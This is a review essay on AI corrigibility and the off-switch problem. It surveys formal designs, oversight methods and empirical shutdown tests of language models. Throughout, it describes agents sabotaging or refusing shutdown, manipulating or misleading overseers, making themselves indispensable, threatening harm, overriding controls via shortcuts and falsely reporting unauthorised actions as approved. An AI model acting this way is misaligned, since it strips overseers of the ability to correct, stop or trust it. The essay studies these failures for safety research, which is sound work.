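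Ranking one aim above all others causes trouble when the agent can only make that aim more or less likely. An agent that ranked "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown largely avoids this problem, since the command is clear and people can plan for its consequences. That seems right once someone has given the command. But an agent that ranked the probability of obeying future commands first might never leave its overseer's side, in case it missed one. Designers can avoid this by ranking what the agent does now instead of what may happen later.

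### Three requirements for a safe agent

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe agents need uncertainty and incomplete preferences as well as ranked values. Their argument for uncertainty comes from their signalling game, in which an agent that is certain what a fallible overseer wants never does best by deferring to her.

Here the overseer has incomplete preferences, whereas in Thornley's design the agent does. Suppose an agent makes her choose between a cheap hotel and one by the sea, and she finds neither better. She may give more weight to price one day and to the view the next, and so contradict herself. This looks like error to the agent, and an agent without uncertainty will bypass an overseer who seems to make errors. The remedy is to let her answer that she cannot compare the two. Developers who train language models on people's choices between two answers usually don't offer this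 option. The drawback of allowing it is that the agent may also find its own options incomparable and take no action.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that ranking is needed because the agent must prefer shutdown when the overseer has ordered it and prefer to keep running when she has not. An agent could fail to learn this from examples of her choices. If the examples leave out which order she had given, the agent learns whichever preference is more common, and then always tries either to block the switch or to cause a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build in the priority of shutdown and have the agent learn only her preferences about the task.

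These requirements do not all serve the same purpose. An agent that ranks obedience first will stop when told to even if it is certain that the overseer is wrong, so its uncertainty affects only how it does the task. The ranking is necessary only if the value of the task can grow without limit. In combining ranking with uncertainty, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the overseer makes mistakes about the task but not about whether she wants a shutdown. An overseer who can only partly predict the agent may know that she wants a shutdown and still be mistaken in wanting one.

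### Five ranked scores

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five scores and adds them up, with weights that make the earlier scores dominate. The weights in this table are illustrative and assume a task worth between -20 and +20.

| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting; -1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 200 |
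| Switch access | 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged; down to -1 if it alters that chance | 150 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the overseer is true; -1 if anything is false | 110 |
| Low impact | 0 if it leaves a set of other measures, such as the power supply, as they would have been had it done nothing; down to -1 if it changes them | 100 |
| Task | The value of the result | 1 |

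Call the weights w1 to w5, the largest possible task value B, and the smallest impact penalty above zero c. The weights must satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

- w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B × w5. In the example, 200 > 110 + 50 + 20.
- w3 > w4/2 + B × w5. In the example, 110 > 50 + 20.
- w4 > 2B × w5/c. If c is 0.5, this means 100 > 80.

The theorem for a single round uses the off-switch game with private information, but also lets the agent send messages. It shows that the best policy always waits for a verdict, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has no measured impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof compares extremes:

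1. The worst an agent can do while waiting is to lie, have the greatest possible impact and get the worst task result. Its total is 200 - 110 - 100 - 20 = -30.
2. The best it can do while acting without approval or switching itself off is -200 + 110 + 20 = -70. Waiting is therefore always better.
3. Among agents that wait, the worst total with only true statements is 190 and the best with a lie is 110, so the agent tells the truth.
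4. Any measured impact subtracts at least 50, while the task can make a difference of at most 40, so the agent avoids impact.

This argument does not depend on what either player has seen or how often the overseer errs. In the first file deletion game, the agent would always ask. It would also report the type of code, because that raises its task score, provided that the designers had not counted deleting files as an impact. If they had, the agent would avoid deleting files, the job it was built for. The proof also assumes that some true message with no measured impact is always available.

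A truthful agent need not tell the overseer everything. If the task score differed from what she values, the agent could choose true statements that won her approval for something she would regret. Nayebi replies in a 2026 revision that the impact score blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. This protection depends on the list of measures, and the overseer is unlikely to have listed a result she cannot foresee.

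Because the agent adds up its scores, the ranking holds only while the task score is capped, so it is not strictly lexicographic. With the weights above, an agent offered an uncapped task worth 1,000 would disable the switch to carry it out.

### What happens when the scores are slightly wrong

A real agent would have to learn its scores, and would not plan perfectly. Nayebi measures the first problem by the model error, which is the largest gap between the learned total and the true one in any possible situation. The control error measures how far the agent's plan falls short of the best. In one round, the probability that the agent acts without a verdict, lies or has a measured impact is at most

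(control error + 4 × model error) × (1/40 + 1/80 + 1/10).

The three fractions come from the margins in the proof: 40 for waiting, 80 for telling the truth and 10 for avoiding impact. If both errors are 0.1, the limit is about 7 per cent. Keeping the errors that small is demanding, because the deference score has a weight of 200, so it could be wrong by at most 0.0005. The paper's summary describes the errors as averages, but the proof depends on a limit on the largest error. Training often produces scores that are accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, such as an emergency shutdown.

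The theorem for many rounds also covers agents that create other agents, which inherit the same five scores. The problem of accumulating tasks arises again here, because later rewards can add up to more than the present margin. Nayebi therefore discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so a reward n rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 - γ) times the largest score possible in a round.

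According to the proof, suitable weights exist whenever γ is below one-third, at least if the smallest impact penalty is 1. This bound appears too high. Raising the fourth weight requires raising the three above it, and all four increase what later rounds can be worth. The most favourable weights are close to the ratio 2:1:1:1, with a negligible weight on the task. Each margin is then about 1 and the largest score about 5, so 1 must exceed 10γ/(1 - γ), which requires γ to be below one-eleventh. An agent that cares so little about the next round is of limited use for long projects. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

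Errors also matter more as the number of rounds grows. The upper bound on the probability of failure contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. If γ is one-twentieth, this factor is 421 for three rounds and about 168,000 for five. It grows because an agent that hardly values the fifth round can misbehave in it with almost no effect on its total. The theorem therefore guarantees obedience from a flawless agent but gives little assurance about a slightly flawed one over a long task.

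The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. One concerns a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, but over ten rounds this guarantee allows a 96 per cent chance that the measure exceeds 0.9. The other is that people will be no worse off than if they had shut the agent down at the start, but it applies only if the agent makes no errors and every safe outcome has the maximum value.

In 2025 Nayebi described the framework as implementable and suggested ways to measure each score in language models. In the 2026 version, however, Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for such models.

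### Agents altered by an attacker

An attacker might overwrite the five scores, and Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and its surroundings, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else while it runs, and breaks the rules if it halts. A program that could correctly check every agent could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

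This means an overseer cannot count on any general test for an agent that somebody has tampered with, although engineers may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one designed to be easy to verify.

Nayebi also argues that checking an agent becomes practical over a fixed number of steps, by running the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it misbehaves. Nayebi claims that the checker can recognise agents with no chance of misbehaving within those steps. But the test in the proof passes any agent with an estimated rate below one-quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

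### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would prevent the agent from shutting down until it had done some useful work. For instance, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in return for completed tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people.

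They claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use falling below some level, and reward the agent in training whenever it pressed a button that shut it down.
- The agent has less reason to go to extremes. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them and making spares. An agent that has shut down cannot do anything more.
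- The goal works as a tripwire. If people arrange the barrier so that only a dangerous ability can get past it, an agent that develops the ability will shut down without anyone having to notice.

The tripwire is attractive to an overseer who cannot follow what the agent is doing, but she has to foresee which abilities are dangerous and build a barrier for each. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it doesn't help much with an agent that has secretly acquired another goal and behaves well until its release. Training may also teach the agent to value pressing the button instead of the shutdown that follows, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. They mention the possible remedy of giving the agent only negative rewards, so that the best it can do is end them.

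Soares and colleagues raised the more basic objection that such an agent may force people to shut it down. Suppose it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of earning its shutdown by working, and a 99 per cent chance of getting it by threatening to wipe a hospital's records. If it cares about nothing else, it will make the threat. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious. They point out that if an agent tries to disempower people first, anyone who notices can let it shut down at once. This would end the immediate danger, but an agent that expected people to give in would have even more reason to make threats.

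How the agent gets itself shut down depends on what mistakes the overseer makes. If she stops it whenever she doesn't understand what it is doing, it can get shut down by acting incomprehensibly, without doing any useful work. If she can't tell finished work from a convincing imitation, it has a reason to produce the imitation. Goldstein and Robinson describe a similar failure in training, where a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball by hovering in front of it.

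### The price of obeying a wrong verdict

An agent in the original off-switch game obeys only when it expects to gain from obeying. Christiano's agent, which counts bypassing the overseer as a loss, would give up a limited amount of the task's value to obey her. An agent that ranks obedience first has no such limit, so a mistaken shutdown can lose any amount of that value.

Wrong approvals can also cause harm. In the single-round game, Nayebi's agent must propose its action even if it has discovered that the action is worth -20, because switching itself off would lower its deference score. It can warn the overseer, but if she approves everything, it will take the harmful action. An ordinary agent that shared her interests would switch itself off. With more rounds and more actions to choose from, Nayebi's agent could propose something harmless instead.

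Nayebi recognises that obedience does not guarantee a good result. In one of the paper's examples, the action is worth -2 and shutdown is worth -1, but the overseer always approves, so an obedient agent ends up with -2. The paper's guarantee that a single round will be beneficial requires the overseer to stop the agent whenever her own evidence suggests that the action is worse than shutdown. She does not need to know everything the agent knows, but she must not approve by default or make careless mistakes.

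Supporters of strict obedience can reply that a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal to stop. People can restart an agent they stopped by mistake, but they may be unable to undo what it does after ignoring them. In the base example, deferring to an overseer who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 4.4 if each mistaken stop loses the full 10. If she can restart the agent and the delay loses only 1, deferring is worth about 5.7.

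The reply fails when stopping is itself dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot can take over. Without such a person, the system needs a safe state to fall back on. Someone has to arrange the backup or the safe state before the emergency, and an overseer who cannot predict what the agent will be doing may not know what a shutdown would leave unfinished.

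The reply also fails when delay itself causes harm, as with a warning that must go out within minutes. Small losses can add up if the overseer stops nearly everything she doesn't understand. The reply also depends on the right person holding the switch. A thief who stole it could halt a hospital's systems, and an agent that put obedience first would not resist.

Even where stopping wrongly does less harm than continuing wrongly, this justifies only a large but finite penalty for disobedience. The argument for an unlimited penalty is that the agent's estimates may be wrong. Carey's faulty agent believed that a plan worth -50 was worth 54, and a worse error could exceed any finite penalty. Ranking shutdown strictly above the task protects the overseer from such errors, but the agent will also stop when its high estimate is correct.

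## Keeping the overseer able to judge

An agent that obeys every order to stop is still dangerous if the overseer doesn't give the order. She may not give it because she doesn't understand what the agent is doing, because the agent has misled her, or because it has arranged matters so that stopping it would be worse than letting it go on. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what else must be true for an off switch to protect the person who holds it.

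### Three conditions for a useful switch

Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking to it as long as possible. It first chooses how to steer the conversation, which may affect whether the user asks it to stop. If she does, it then chooses whether to stop or open a new window and carry on.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the overseer asked the agent to shut down, it certainly would, along with any other agents it had created. This must hold even for requests that she is never going to make.
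- Vigilance: she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she can expect to do better by stopping the agent than by letting it continue. The agent must not act in a way that undermines this. She may also ask when there is no need.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would, on average, leave her no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

Together these conditions guarantee the overseer an average outcome of at least 0. If she has reason to stop the agent, she asks and it stops. If she stops it unnecessarily, she gets the value of shutdown, and if she lets it continue, she expects at least that much. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if she always shut it down, which is worth at least 0 under the caution condition.

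The guarantee fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or -20, stopping it is worth 0, and the overseer can tell which value the action has.

| What the agent does | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | +10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ignores her request to stop | +10 | -20 | -5 |
| Misleads her so that she never asks | +10 | -20 | -5 |
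| Makes stopping cost her 30 | +10 | -20 | -5 |

In the last row, the agent might have dismantled the only other system that could do its job. It would still obey the overseer, and she is still watching it properly, but she is right to leave it on and accept a loss of 20, because switching it off would lose 30.

Vigilance is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. In the base example, an overseer who cannot tell the +10 from the -20 counts as vigilant if she approves every time. All three conditions can then hold while she averages 1 instead of 7. She could even be vigilant with no information at all, by always asking for shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that she can ask for shutdown less often if she knows more about what the agent will do.

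But she must not be wrong about how the agent behaves, because the definition uses the results of its actual behaviour. Suppose the agent in the table hides all warnings. If she knows this, she expects -5 from letting it continue and will stop it every time. If she thinks it reports honestly, she will take silence as good news and let the bad actions through. She is then not vigilant, even though she reasons soundly from her beliefs.

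An overseer may also fail to use the understanding she has. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that an organisation with enough expertise and staff to oversee a system may still decide not to, because of the cost.

### Stopping without being asked

An agent could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down, whether or not the overseer asks, whenever this would leave her better off, judged on the information she has. If the agent is also cautious, this gives the same guarantee as before without constant supervision.

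But a shutdown-aligned agent may take control away from the user. One version of the chatbot manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It stops exactly when it should, but she has no control over whether it stops.

Non-obstruction, a test that Alex Turner proposed in 2020, detects the difference. An agent is non-obstructive if an overseer who changed her mind about what she values, and acted accordingly, would still do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. The manipulative chatbot fails because a user who came to care only about having her instructions followed would get -1 from this chatbot and 0 from shutting it down.

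Carey and Everitt proved that an agent passes this test, for every change of mind that does not make the overseer less vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. The agent need not be cautious, because the test compares it with shutdown, however bad the agent has made shutdown. An agent that has made itself indispensable can therefore pass. The result also requires perfect obedience and vigilance, because for any lapse, however rare, she might have held values that would make it arbitrarily bad.

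If a cautious agent can reliably shut itself down but doesn't always do so, enough uncertainty about the overseer's values forces it to let her make an informed request and then comply. This argument, like that of the off-switch game, no longer applies once the agent has learned her values or thinks it has.

### How a working switch falls idle

An agent can undermine the overseer's vigilance without aiming to affect whether she uses the switch. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the overseer raises the agent's normal score but sometimes stops her from asking for a shutdown she wants. They tested utility indifference and causal indifference on this example. A causally indifferent agent prepares for a shutdown request but plans as if it could not affect whether one comes. Both agents obey every request but still manipulate her. With the utility-indifferent agent, she ends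 up with -1/4 on average, when shutting it down would have given her 0. The designs remove the agent's reason to influence her request, but here the influence is a side effect of raising its normal score.

*The Veto Variable*, an unrefereed preprint from August 2026, argues that some agents would influence their overseers on purpose. It divides an overseer's power into her capacity to stop the agent and her propensity to do so. An agent may leave her capacity intact but reduce her propensity, either by making itself indispensable or by influencing what she believes. Even an agent whose goal is human welfare might do this. It would have no reason to get rid of people, but misleading the few who hold the switch might reduce welfare by very little compared with the gains the agent expected for everyone else. By the preprint's own account, this argument fails if welfare includes people's control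 over how they are governed.

Whether influence pays depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the overseer will stop the agent, which would cost it 50, so it expects to lose 10. A campaign to reassure her costs 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of working, which would save the agent 8. It also has a 10 per cent chance of alarming her into a harsher shutdown that costs 60, or 50 more than the agent already expected to lose. By the preprint's method of accounting, the campaign is worth

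0.6 × 8 - 1 - 0.1 × 50 = -1.2,

so the agent does better to leave her alone. If the chance of alarming her were only 4 per cent, the campaign would be worth +1.8. An overseer who can follow little of what the agent does is therefore a more tempting target. But if she had only a 2 per cent chance of stopping it in the first place, the agent would expect to lose only 1, and the campaign could not pay for itself.

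These figures are only illustrative, and the preprint acknowledges that its argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. The argument also applies only to an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseer to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep her well informed.

The preprint's distinction between trust and capture is useful even if one rejects the rest of the preprint. An overseer may stop using her switch out of trust, because she has watched the agent accurately and found it reliable, or through capture, because the agent has distorted what she sees. The two can look the same from outside, but one can tell them apart by asking whether the agent's plan would do just as well if everything she saw were true. If she cannot evaluate what she sees, though, any fall in her readiness to intervene would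 count as capture on the preprint's account, because she cannot make an informed choice.

### When a helpful agent hides things

An agent that wants exactly what the overseer wants may also limit what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, say that an action interferes with a person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and told her more. They found three reasons for a helpful assistant to interfere:

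- To pass on what it knows. A user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which ones will work on her system, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. It should remove the versions that won't work.
- To find out what she wants. A user has to choose between two computers with the same type of processor. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type, so that her choice reveals which type she prefers. It can then make later choices for her.
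- To prevent mistakes. A user must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. If she makes softmax errors with b = 1, she can expect 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, because the manual makes her careless when only 1 is at stake.

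The first reason disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it knows, and the second disappears if she can also tell it what she wants. The third can remain even when neither has any private information.

How hiding information affects the overseer depends on whether she knows the assistant's policy. A user who knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies never reduces her information, when we include what she can infer from knowing the assistant's policy. They also showed that a person who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant interferes with what she sees. An overseer who can only partly predict her agent may lack that knowledge. If the agent hides minor warnings to save her time, and she thinks it shows her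 everything, she may take the absence of warnings as proof of safety.

Common interests can also lead an assistant to reveal problems. In one example, an assistant installs a program on a machine where someone has switched off error messages, and the installation has a 50 per cent chance of working. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. Without error messages, she should not run it, and her payoff is 0. If the assistant switches the messages back on, she can check whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which raises her expected payoff to 0.5.

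### Help from other AI systems

An overseer who cannot judge a proposal alone may be able to judge it with help from other AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to get past it. They rated the models' skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

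| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find one hidden enemy | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The judge improves, the debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, the saboteur faster |
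| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% | The monitor improves, the AI hardly does |

The estimates generally fall as the gap widens. The estimate for debate levels off at about 50 per cent, which is how often a judge would be right by guessing. A verdict that is right 51.7 per cent of the time would fall short of the 54 per cent needed in the base example.

These estimates already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The chain works only if every link holds, so three links that each hold 80 per cent of the time would succeed together only 51 per cent of the time.

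The estimates are rough. The general ratings of the models tested, which date from early 2025, differed by at most 274 points, so the researchers extended the fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. They also found that the more capable models in Backdoor Code were more likely to produce sabotage that worked, but their sabotage was no harder to spot.

Later work suggests that a weaker model's ability to judge a stronger one depends on more than the gap in ability between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a setup in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Adding the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, and made no clear difference in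 the other two. One of the three was the pairing with the widest gap, in which the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic problems and the judge 12.5 per cent.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. An overseer who tends to approve what she doesn't understand needs this kind of help. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so she may not need a long debate. But five pairings is a small sample, and a computer could check every answer in these tests, which is seldom possible with an agent's plans.

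People may gain more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Weighted votes did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, possibly by chance.

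If the overseer in the base example were this accurate, deferring to her would be worth about 1.5 at 57.6 per cent and 2.5 at 65.3 per cent, compared with 1 for acting without her. The gain is modest, and answering a question about mirror life or supersonic aircraft is different from deciding whether to stop an agent.

### Acting in stages

The overseer can also let the agent begin, watch what happens, and then decide whether it should continue. She no longer has to predict everything, because she can observe some of it.

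In the base example, deferring to a single advance verdict with an accuracy of 0.8 is worth 4.4. Suppose the overseer instead lets every action start and judges it soon afterward, when her accuracy is 0.95 for both good and bad actions. Stopping a bad action at that point limits the loss to 2, and stopping a good one results in no gain or loss.

1. The action is good with probability 0.7, and she lets 95 per cent of good actions continue. This contributes 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65.
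2. The action is bad with probability 0.3. She stops 95 per cent of bad actions at a loss of 2 and lets the rest run to a loss of 20. This subtracts 0.3 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.87.
3. Deferring is therefore worth 6.65 - 0.87, or about 5.8.

The early loss could rise to about 6.8 before a single advance verdict became better than deferring in stages. But the overseer has to become more accurate by watching. If her accuracy stayed at 0.8, deferring in stages would have a value of only 3.9, and with an early loss of 2 she needs an accuracy of at least 0.84 to match the advance verdict. Adding the advance verdict to the later one doesn't help either. If their errors were independent, the value would fall from 5.8 to about 5.1, because the advance verdict would block a fifth of the good actions before she could see how they were going.

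Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment in a longer task as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the agent has already done counts as the first decision. Obedience, vigilance and caution then have to hold at every stage. By this standard the example is not quite cautious, because stopping every action after the first stage would give an average of -0.6. The loss comes from running the first stage to find out which actions are bad.

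The staged plan may not be worth using if the first step is irreversible. An agent can't take back a confidential email it has sent or restore a file after deleting the only copy. If a bad action did its full damage of 20 at the start, the staged plan would be worth only 0.65, which is less than acting without the overseer. Carey and Everitt mention methods that encourage an agent to choose actions with small or reversible effects and don't require knowing exactly what the overseer values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a method of this general kind, with formal guarantees, for agents that act in a sequence of steps.

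Stages also fail when the harm stays hidden. Suppose some bad actions look good at first, and the overseer lets 95 per cent of those continue. If more than about 28 per cent of bad actions are like this, she would do better to give a single verdict in advance. Sabotage in a program may take effect only on one input, and a trial run without that input would show nothing wrong. An agent that wanted to get past her could also behave well until the last check. Observation therefore catches an agent's honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate concealment.

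More stages also mean more verdicts for the overseer to give. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests for approval pile up. Beyond a certain point, further requests make the system less safe because she starts to approve them without proper scrutiny. This result assumes that reviewers tire in this way, and the paper does not present it as a finding about real people. If the assumption is right, an overseer should save her attention for the last point before each step she could not undo.

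## Testing shutdown behaviour in current models

Language models may not behave like the agent in the off-switch game, so researchers have tested how they respond when somebody tries to stop them.

### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests:

1. They take a recording of an agent doing a task and cut it off at some point.
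2. They insert one of six requests to stop. One is a plain instruction to stop, another reports an emergency halt by a human overseer, and a third says that the task has been cancelled.
3. They show the result to a model as its own work so far and record what it does next. It can stop, postpone, refuse or carry on working. It can also first check a digital signature that proves the request came from the authorised operator.

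The researchers blocked any further work, so the test records what a model tried to do. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six requests and ten cut-off points per task. The table shows how often each model postponed, refused or tried to carry on.

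| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Most models nearly always complied, but a low rate of non-compliance does not always mean that the model stopped, because the researchers separately counted replies that contained neither a decision nor any work. On Terminal-Bench, these made up 20 per cent of DeepSeek's replies and 14 per cent of Qwen's, and each model stopped in fewer than three-quarters of the tests.

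Some of the failures may be misunderstandings. When a SWE-chat request simply told the model to stop, in 46 per cent of the failures that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Other models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi treated a budget warning that also told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

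### Whether the request is genuine

An agent can't learn its overseer's wishes from a stop request that somebody else sent. In 39 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model wrote that the request looked suspicious. Most of these failures were from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in such cases.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the check. They report the failure rate rose for every model on at least one of the two collections they used. But they counted replies without a decision as failures only in the runs without the check, so the share of requests that made a model stop is a fairer comparison. In another test, they hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in files and data that the model read during its task, and the correct response was to carry on.

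| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Stopped, with check | Stopped, without check | Hidden requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 74% | 53% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72% | 93% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 71% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 96% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99% | 93% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 96% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 94% | 77% | 1 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the request. DeepSeek was the exception, perhaps because it handled the extra instructions poorly. Without the check, Gemini reliably obeyed genuine requests but also obeyed most of the fake ones, so a stranger could usually stop it too.

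In SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. Although there were few failures overall, doubt about the sender cannot explain all of them.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

An earlier test attracted more attention because models interfered with the shutdown itself. Palisade Research released early results in 2025, and Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the test in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. The models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when told to allow it. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

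Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) argues that unclear instructions explain most of this behaviour. The models were told to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, but could not do both. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
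| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the first figure does not mean that the model sabotaged 93 per cent of the shutdowns. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade's own clearer instructions had not removed the problem completely, and they worked less well in Google DeepMind's version of the test too, so the exact wording matters a great deal. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, which could matter for a model that receives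 millions of requests.

The analysis concludes that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive. One reader replied that this misses the point. The reader was worried about the model reasoning that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and said that clear instructions might override this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers answered that the model only needed to follow instructions and notice that shutdown would block this particular task, so the test was not evidence of a more general tendency to preserve itself.

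The researchers seem right to doubt that Gemini has a survival drive, but the coffee robot resisted shutdown without one, simply because its task was unfinished. Gemini's behaviour fits this pattern, including its perfect compliance after the task was done. The remedy that worked was telling the model that shutdown came first, which resembles the designs that rank shutdown above the task. But a prompt only gives the model an instruction, which it may not follow in every situation.

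### Changing one condition at a time

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, such as preserving a training run before a cost limit ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which in some tasks meant overriding a shutdown or maintenance control. The researchers changed one condition at a time to separate several possible causes of the models' behaviour.

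The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The changes had very different effects:

- Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 to 37 runs in 210.
- Making the rule against the shortcut vague raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and permitting the shortcut raised it by 6.2.
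- When the shortcut was permitted but no longer useful, the rate was 7.6 points lower than when it was permitted and useful.
- Telling the model that success was critical made no difference.

The models therefore responded to whether the shortcut helped, as an agent pursuing a goal would. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the model had tried the official procedure first. The researchers also repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect. These samples are small, but they suggest that some models bypass an overseer partly because they have no obvious way to ask her.

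Some of the models' final reports were false. In one, the model described an unauthorised transfer of funds as "finance-approved". An overseer who relied on that report would have misjudged the work, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

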